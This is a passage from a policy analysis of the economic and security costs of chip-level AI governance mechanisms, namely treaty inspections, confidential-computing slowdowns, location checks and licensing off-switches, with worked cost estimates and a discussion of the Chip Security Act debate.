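A treaty on AI development would need its own agreement on who pays. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who would visit data centres, count chips and install security cameras. They think inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips, because developers could link many such sites for one training run. Covering small sites would add to the cost, since each visit would check fewer chips.

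Suppose a treaty body spends $100 million a year monitoring two countries, one with 15 million chips and the other with 5 million. If they split the bill equally, the first pays $3.33 per chip and the second pays $10. If they pay in proportion to their chips, both pay $5 per chip. The proportional rule seems fairer but gives each country a small reason to declare fewer chips. A country that planned to cheat would have much stronger reasons to hide them.

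Shared facilities would add to the cost. Checking 1% of the work of a 100,000-GPU cluster would take about 1,000 GPUs, which would cost around $42 million at the rack price and would have to be housed in a data centre that both countries trust. If only one country paid for the GPUs, the other might suspect it of tampering with them. Joint payment would give both countries a claim to oversee the purchase and installation, though it would not prevent tampering.

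Any slowdown would probably matter more in the negotiations than the treaty body's budget. If the rules slowed all 15 million of the first country's chips by 3%, replacing the lost computing would cost about $19 billion at the same price per GPU. The second country's replacement cost would be about $6 billion. The same slowdown on every chip can therefore cost the two countries very different amounts, although both would lose the same share of their computing.

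### Small chipmakers and foreign rivals

Fixed costs put small chipmakers at a disadvantage even when the same rule applies to everyone. Suppose the high-volume maker from the earlier example sets the market price and raises it by $50 per chip to cover a $100 million programme. The programme costs the low-volume maker $5,000 per chip, and it would lose customers if it raised its price by that much. It has to absorb most of the difference, which would take about a third of the gross profit on a $30,000 chip with a 50% margin.

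A regulator could reduce small chipmakers' disadvantage by funding a shared design or giving them more time to comply. Exempting them would protect them better, but smugglers would then know to buy the exempt chips. A fee on each chip would be easier on small makers than requiring every company to build its own system, because the total a company paid would grow with its sales.

A rule that covers only some countries also shifts costs between competitors. Huizenga's version would not apply to chips inside the United States, so a cloud company there could avoid costs that a rival in Singapore had to pay. The Commerce Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A US-headquartered company could comply by periodically stating that all chips under its control are accounted for. A foreign company could do the same only if the Secretary judged it reliable, and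 might otherwise have to pay for location pings or audits.

Chipmakers not covered by the rule would also gain. A $250 charge on a $30,000 American chip would give a foreign rival with an equally good product a price advantage of 0.8%. A 12% slowdown would be equivalent to raising the American chip's price by about $4,090, or 13.6%. Huizenga's version would require the Commerce Secretary to assess foreign competition every year. It would permit a waiver only if the Secretary found that the rules put an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that other export-control powers had not dealt with the foreign chips. American vendors could lose sales well before all three conditions were met.

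## Whether the costs are small enough to accept

An overhead that a chip vendor would barely notice can still be too high for a state that depends on the chips. The vendor loses profit, the developer loses computing power, and the state may lose ground to its rivals and take on new security risks. Each would also weigh its own losses against a different benefit.

| Party | What it could lose | When it has reason to accept |
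|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Profit, through added costs or lost sales | The mechanism opens or protects sales worth more than the loss |
| Developer | Computing | The loss costs less than a penalty or a lost market, or the feature also protects its models |
| State | Capability relative to rivals, and security if the mechanism fails or someone misuses it | Being able to check on others is worth more than the loss |

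O'Gara and colleagues say that a mechanism must be economically viable to include. The cheaper mechanisms easily meet that condition for a vendor. Nvidia makes a gross profit of about $22,400 on a $30,000 chip, so one extra export sale would pay for a year of location checks on 1,200 to 3,500 chips. If Nvidia absorbed the full $1,010 cost of an add-on guarantee processor, it would need to sell 4.7% more chips to earn the same gross profit. It could not make that many extra chips during a shortage, so it would have to raise prices or accept a lower gross profit.

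### Turning a slowdown into a delay

The case for accepting a slowdown is that it reduces throughput by only a few per cent and that AI chips improve quickly. If both are true, the owner of a slowed chip can soon make up the lost computing power by buying newer chips, so the loss amounts to a short delay.

Suppose that a dollar buys *g* times as much computing each year, and that a feature removes a share *x* of throughput. After *t* years, the same budget buys (1 − *x*)*g*^*t* times the original amount of usable computing. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for *t* gives

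delay in years = ln(1/(1 − *x*)) / ln(*g*).

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a recent value for *g* of 1.49, with a 90% confidence range of 1.36 to 1.66. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of AI chips sold each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the inflation-adjusted spending on them, then fitted a growth trend. Its *Trends in AI* gives two faster growth rates, one for the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter and one for the computing used to train frontier language models. The table applies the formula to all of them.

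| What grows | Growth per year | Delay at 3% loss | Delay at 12% loss | Delay at 30% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 1.49 times | 0.9 months | 3.8 months | 10.7 months |
| Performance per dollar, 2023 to mid-2024 | 1.06 times | 6.3 months | 26 months | 73 months |
| Performance per dollar, after mid-2024 | About 2 times | 0.5 months | 2.2 months | 6.2 months |
| Computing power of new chips | 2.5 times | 0.4 months | 1.7 months | 4.7 months |
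| Computing used in frontier training | 5 times | 0.2 months | 1.0 months | 2.7 months |

The top row is the fairest comparison for a developer with a fixed budget. The bottom two rows give shorter delays mainly because they include continued growth in spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, so a fivefold yearly increase in training compute includes only about a 1.4-fold gain in compute per dollar.

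The pace of improvement also varied around the average. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A developer who accepted a 12% loss might therefore recover it within weeks or wait a year or more, depending on how soon the next generation of chips arrived.

A 3% loss amounts to a delay of only 0.9 months, but replacing the lost performance in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would cost $129 million. Newer chips also lose 3%, so their owner stays permanently about a month behind where it would otherwise have been.

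The gap could widen with faster chips. Suppose a training step takes 0.88 seconds of arithmetic and 0.12 seconds of fixed delay from CC mode, which is a 12% loss. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed cuts the arithmetic to 0.44 seconds but leaves the delay at 0.12 seconds. The loss is then 21%, and the owner is 7.3 months behind instead of 3.8. Larger models and better drivers would counteract this effect, but Blackwell's launches slow down more in CC mode than Hopper's do.

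### When the loss is more than a few per cent

Serving a model in CC mode reduces performance by only a few per cent if the software has been adapted. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on B200s, the loss ranged from 1.5% with patched software and long answers to 39% with a standard software release and a small model. If performance improves by 49% a year, those losses equal delays of two weeks and 15 months respectively. An operator who could not get adapted software would therefore have good reason to reject a rule that a large developer could accept.

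Nobody knows how much performance large training runs would lose. The 10 to 32% loss measured on single servers equals a delay of 3 to 12 months. If routing data through the CPU halved the throughput of a run spread over many servers, the delay would be 1.7 years. That range is too wide for a developer to sensibly agree to the loss or for a government to truthfully promise that it will be small.

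The case for accepting the costs is strongest for mechanisms that do not encrypt the GPU's traffic. If a chip spends 0.0014% of its time signing location replies, the equivalent delay is about 18 minutes. Lost speed is not a serious objection to these mechanisms, though there may be others.

### Shared and one-sided losses

A state cares less about how much computing it has than about how much it has compared with its rivals. Take two countries with 15 million and 5 million equally good chips, and a rule that costs 12% of throughput:

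| Who loses 12% | Larger country's usable computing | Smaller country's usable computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 million chips | 5 million chips | 3.0 |
| Both | 13.2 million | 4.4 million | 3.0 |
| Only the larger | 13.2 million | 5 million | 2.6 |
| Only the smaller | 15 million | 4.4 million | 3.4 |

If both countries lose 12%, both are delayed by 3.8 months and neither gains on the other. A government that wants slower AI development might even count the delay as a benefit. If only one country loses 12%, its rival gains 3.8 months on it.

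A lead of a few months can matter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails the best closed models by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. A 12% performance loss that affected only the closed models' developers would set their computing back by 3.8 months on a fixed budget, or about one month if their training computing kept growing fivefold a year. Their lead would probably shrink by less than that, because some progress comes from better algorithms, which slower chips would not undo.

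Baker and colleagues warn that a state that follows the rules when its rivals do not may fall behind them without making anyone much safer. If one country takes precautions with a dangerous kind of model and its rival does not, the model still gets built. This is the main reason for verification, so a state might accept a 12% loss under a well-enforced treaty but refuse a 3% loss that it would bear alone.

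The same rule can also reduce two countries' usable computing by different amounts. If the larger country had adapted its software and lost 3%, while the smaller one lost 30%, the ratio of their usable computing would rise from 3.0 to 4.2. Negotiators could reduce this problem by sharing software patches, or by limiting usable computing instead of the number of chips.

### What a cheat gains by disabling a feature

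An owner who secretly turns off a feature that reduces throughput by a share *x* raises throughput by *x*/(1 − *x*). The gain is 3.1% for a 3% loss, 13.6% for a 12% loss and 43% for a 30% loss. The higher a mechanism's overhead, the more protection it needs against owners who would gain by disabling it.

The overhead could also hide a secret training run. Suppose inspectors expect a cluster of 100,000 B200s to lose 12% of its throughput. An owner who had disabled the feature could finish the declared work in 88% of the time, leaving spare capacity equal to 12,000 GPUs. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured on one server, that capacity could perform 10^25 operations in about 15 days. With a 3% overhead, the same work would take about two months. A real run on that many GPUs would be slower, and the owner would also have to forge the attestation reports, since genuine ones should show that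 the feature was off.

Ansari argues that tamper resistance can be imperfect as long as defeating a mechanism costs companies and smugglers more than complying with it, and attacks by states leave evidence that inspectors can find. Replacing a 12% loss costs about $5,680 per GPU, so a commercial owner would gain little from an attack that needed $10,000 of laboratory work on each chip. A software flaw is more dangerous because an owner could pay to find it once and then use it on every chip.

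Large enough penalties can make up for weak protection. If the feature causes a 12% loss, disabling it on 100,000 GPUs would save $568 million. If the owner had a 10% chance of being caught, a penalty above $5.7 billion would make cheating unprofitable even if the attack cost nothing. At a 3% loss, $1.3 billion would be enough.

This reasoning does not work for location checks or off-switches, because someone who defeats them gains much more than the overhead they avoid. A smuggler who disables a location check can use a chip that export controls were meant to deny them, and that use may be worth more than the chip's $30,000 price. Reducing the check's overhead would help honest owners accept it but would not reduce smugglers' incentive to defeat it.

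### The dispute over feasibility

The strongest public objection from chipmakers extends beyond speed to feasibility and cost. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer opposed blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also called the proposed features complex and costly, but did not estimate the cost.

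Representative Bill Foster, however, recalls that Nvidia privately treated the bill's requirements as doable. MIT Technology Review published his recollection on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it. As a co-sponsor, Foster has an interest in the bill looking feasible, just as the Association has an interest in it looking difficult.

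Nvidia's public statements support at least part of what Foster said. CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and adds that working prototypes already run on H100s. Transformer reports that Nvidia believes its GPUs can already gather the timing data.

Foster and Neuffer may both be right, because they were talking about different things. Neuffer objected to on-chip mechanisms in general, which could include new circuits that nobody has built. Foster was describing a bill that a company might satisfy with firmware or, in the version that a House committee passed, with audits. Neither statement helps much in estimating cost, because a mechanism that companies can build may still be expensive, and an untested one may turn out to be cheap.

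The difference will matter more if the requirements become stricter. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the chip could connect. Nvidia's reported confidence about tracking is not evidence that it could build such a licensing system on the same terms.

### Lost sales from distrust

A mechanism that costs nothing to run could still reduce a vendor's revenue by driving buyers away. Neuffer argued that rushed security mandates could undermine global trust in American chips. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* similarly argues that a tracking mandate would give the impression that the US government was tightening its control over American AI products. The article objects to the mandate rather than the technology, since it accepts that companies can have good commercial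 reasons to verify location.

Even a small loss of sales would cost more than the engineering. Nvidia made a gross profit of roughly $87 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026. Losing 1% of its sales would have reduced that profit by about $870 million, nearly nine times the highest estimate for developing a guarantee processor and enclosure. The loss would be much smaller during a shortage, when Nvidia could sell the same chips to other buyers. It would grow once supply caught up with demand or foreign rivals had chips that were nearly as good.

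There is little evidence that buyers would leave. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star, but China is the country the export controls target. Its reaction is weak evidence of how a cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf would respond, since such a company may care more about getting the chips than about tracking. In Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, said that mandatory tracking could backfire if the aim was to preserve American leadership in AI.

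Verification could also increase sales. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States restricts chip exports by country, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If officials could check how buyers used exported chips, they might replace some of these restrictions with narrower ones, and American companies could sell more. Perlo (2026) reports in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that a group of companies that track shipments of sensitive technology has backed the Chip Security Act. Their support is weak evidence that chip sales would rise, since the law might bring them business.

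Whether a vendor accepts the costs therefore depends on what the government offers in return. A tracking rule that comes with access to new markets could pay for itself many times over, while the same rule without any change in export controls would bring only costs and any resulting distrust. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up a rival's own chip industry, and controls work best when companies can manage the cost of complying.

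### Failures that stop legitimate chips

A licensing system can stop chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. Suppose each licence lasts 12 hours, chips renew only when their licences expire, and the expiry times are evenly spaced. A six-hour outage of the licensing service would then stop half of all chips by the time it ended. With 30-day licences, the same outage would stop fewer than 1%.

The average loss of computing from licensing failures would be small. Stopping 100,000 GPUs for a day would lose 0.27% of a year's computing, worth about $11 million at the rental prices used earlier. Eleven such days a year would match a 3% slowdown. But the average understates the harm, because a slowdown leaves every service running, while a licensing failure could stop a hospital's main system and its backup at the same time.

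Designers can prevent most of these failures by having chips renew their licences early. If chips renewed their 12-hour licences after six hours, a failure of less than six hours would not stop any of them. Longer licences would give more protection, but they would let a smuggled chip keep working for longer.

Location checks are most likely to fail by raising a false alarm. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that honest companies would spend time and money on unproven systems and false positives while smugglers carried on through shell companies and resellers. A false alarm that leads to a question from an official takes some staff time, but one that shuts down a data centre does far more harm. CSIS describes the draft Chip Security Act as prohibiting any feature that could disable a chip without due process, which should keep false alarms from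 causing shutdowns.

Hoefer may also underestimate what tracking could achieve. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. The location system discussed earlier would cost $20 million to $57 million over three years, at most about 2% of the value of those chips, so it would not have to stop much smuggling to be worthwhile. CSET says location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

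### New ways to attack a chip

Nvidia's main argument against off-switches is that criminals could use them too. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Hoefer extends the argument to location checks, which he thinks would expose chips to spoofing and targeted attacks and could reveal where sensitive data centres are.

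The argument is much stronger against off-switches than against location checks, because a correctly built location check gives nobody a way to stop the chip. A location check can also use the signing key and network connection that a recent GPU already has, and CAIS Action Fund notes that chips already report their temperature and power use. New firmware for the check might still contain a bug, and a list of chip locations would be valuable to a spy.

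An off-switch that depends on regular licences gives attackers two new targets, the signing keys and the licensing service. They could use stolen keys to license smuggled chips, or cut off the service to stop legitimate chips without breaking any cryptography. CSIS reports that the draft bill would require the Commerce Secretary to ensure that required mechanisms introduce no exploitable vulnerabilities, but this legal duty would not guarantee that the mechanisms are secure.

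A state that imports its chips may worry more about the licensing authority than about hackers. Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement political, because it would give the few states that produce chips power over the rest. An importing state could plan around a 12% slowdown, but not around the risk that a foreign government might switch off its data centres during a crisis.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If every licence renewal needs the approval of three governments, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. If two approvals are enough, two governments must refuse to stop the chips, but two could also keep them running against the wishes of the third. States could avoid this problem by choosing mechanisms that only report and leaving the response to diplomats.

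### What voluntary use can show

Some companies already accept the slowdown from CC mode voluntarily. Tinfoil runs all its customers' models in CC mode, and Nvidia now sells confidential computing to frontier developers. Companies also voluntarily use features that resemble other governance mechanisms. Google tracks the location of the AI chips in its data centres for security, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, and CNAS (2024) notes that many video games rely on a security chip called a trusted platform module.

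These examples show that the overhead is tolerable to users who benefit from the feature. A hospital that could not otherwise send patient records to a cloud model may gladly give up 10% of its throughput. The examples also show that the technology works well enough to sell, which gives vendors a commercial reason to reduce the slowdown. That reduction would help a later mandate.

Voluntary use of confidential computing (CC) mode cannot show how other customers would react to a mandate. The people who choose it are those who find its benefit worth the performance loss, and a mandate would mostly affect people who do not. If 10% of customers accepted a 12% loss, the other 90% might still refuse a loss of 1%. Voluntary users can also turn the feature off for jobs that it slows badly, such as training across many servers, but a mandate might cover those jobs.

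A company that uses CC mode to protect its own secrets has no reason to defeat it. But under a mandate, the same feature would protect a regulator's interests against the chip's owner, and some owners would look for ways around it.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows how quickly voluntary use can stop being informative about whether costs are acceptable. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that Nvidia first presented the software to large cloud companies as a way to manage their GPUs. Huang's written testimony to the Senate on 3 December 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), described it as technology to help detect and prevent smuggling. By then, Nvidia had announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use it. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's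 view that this was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

Nvidia's decision is good evidence that a vendor will accept a location check with almost no overhead when Congress is considering stricter rules. But once the requirement starts, a rising number of enrolled GPUs will no longer be evidence that customers want the service. A cloud company could test customers' tolerance more directly by turning CC mode on, offering the same GPU at several discounts, and recording how many customers took each one. If most developers wanted 30% off to accept a 5% slowdown, the loss of throughput would account for only a small part of what the feature costs them.
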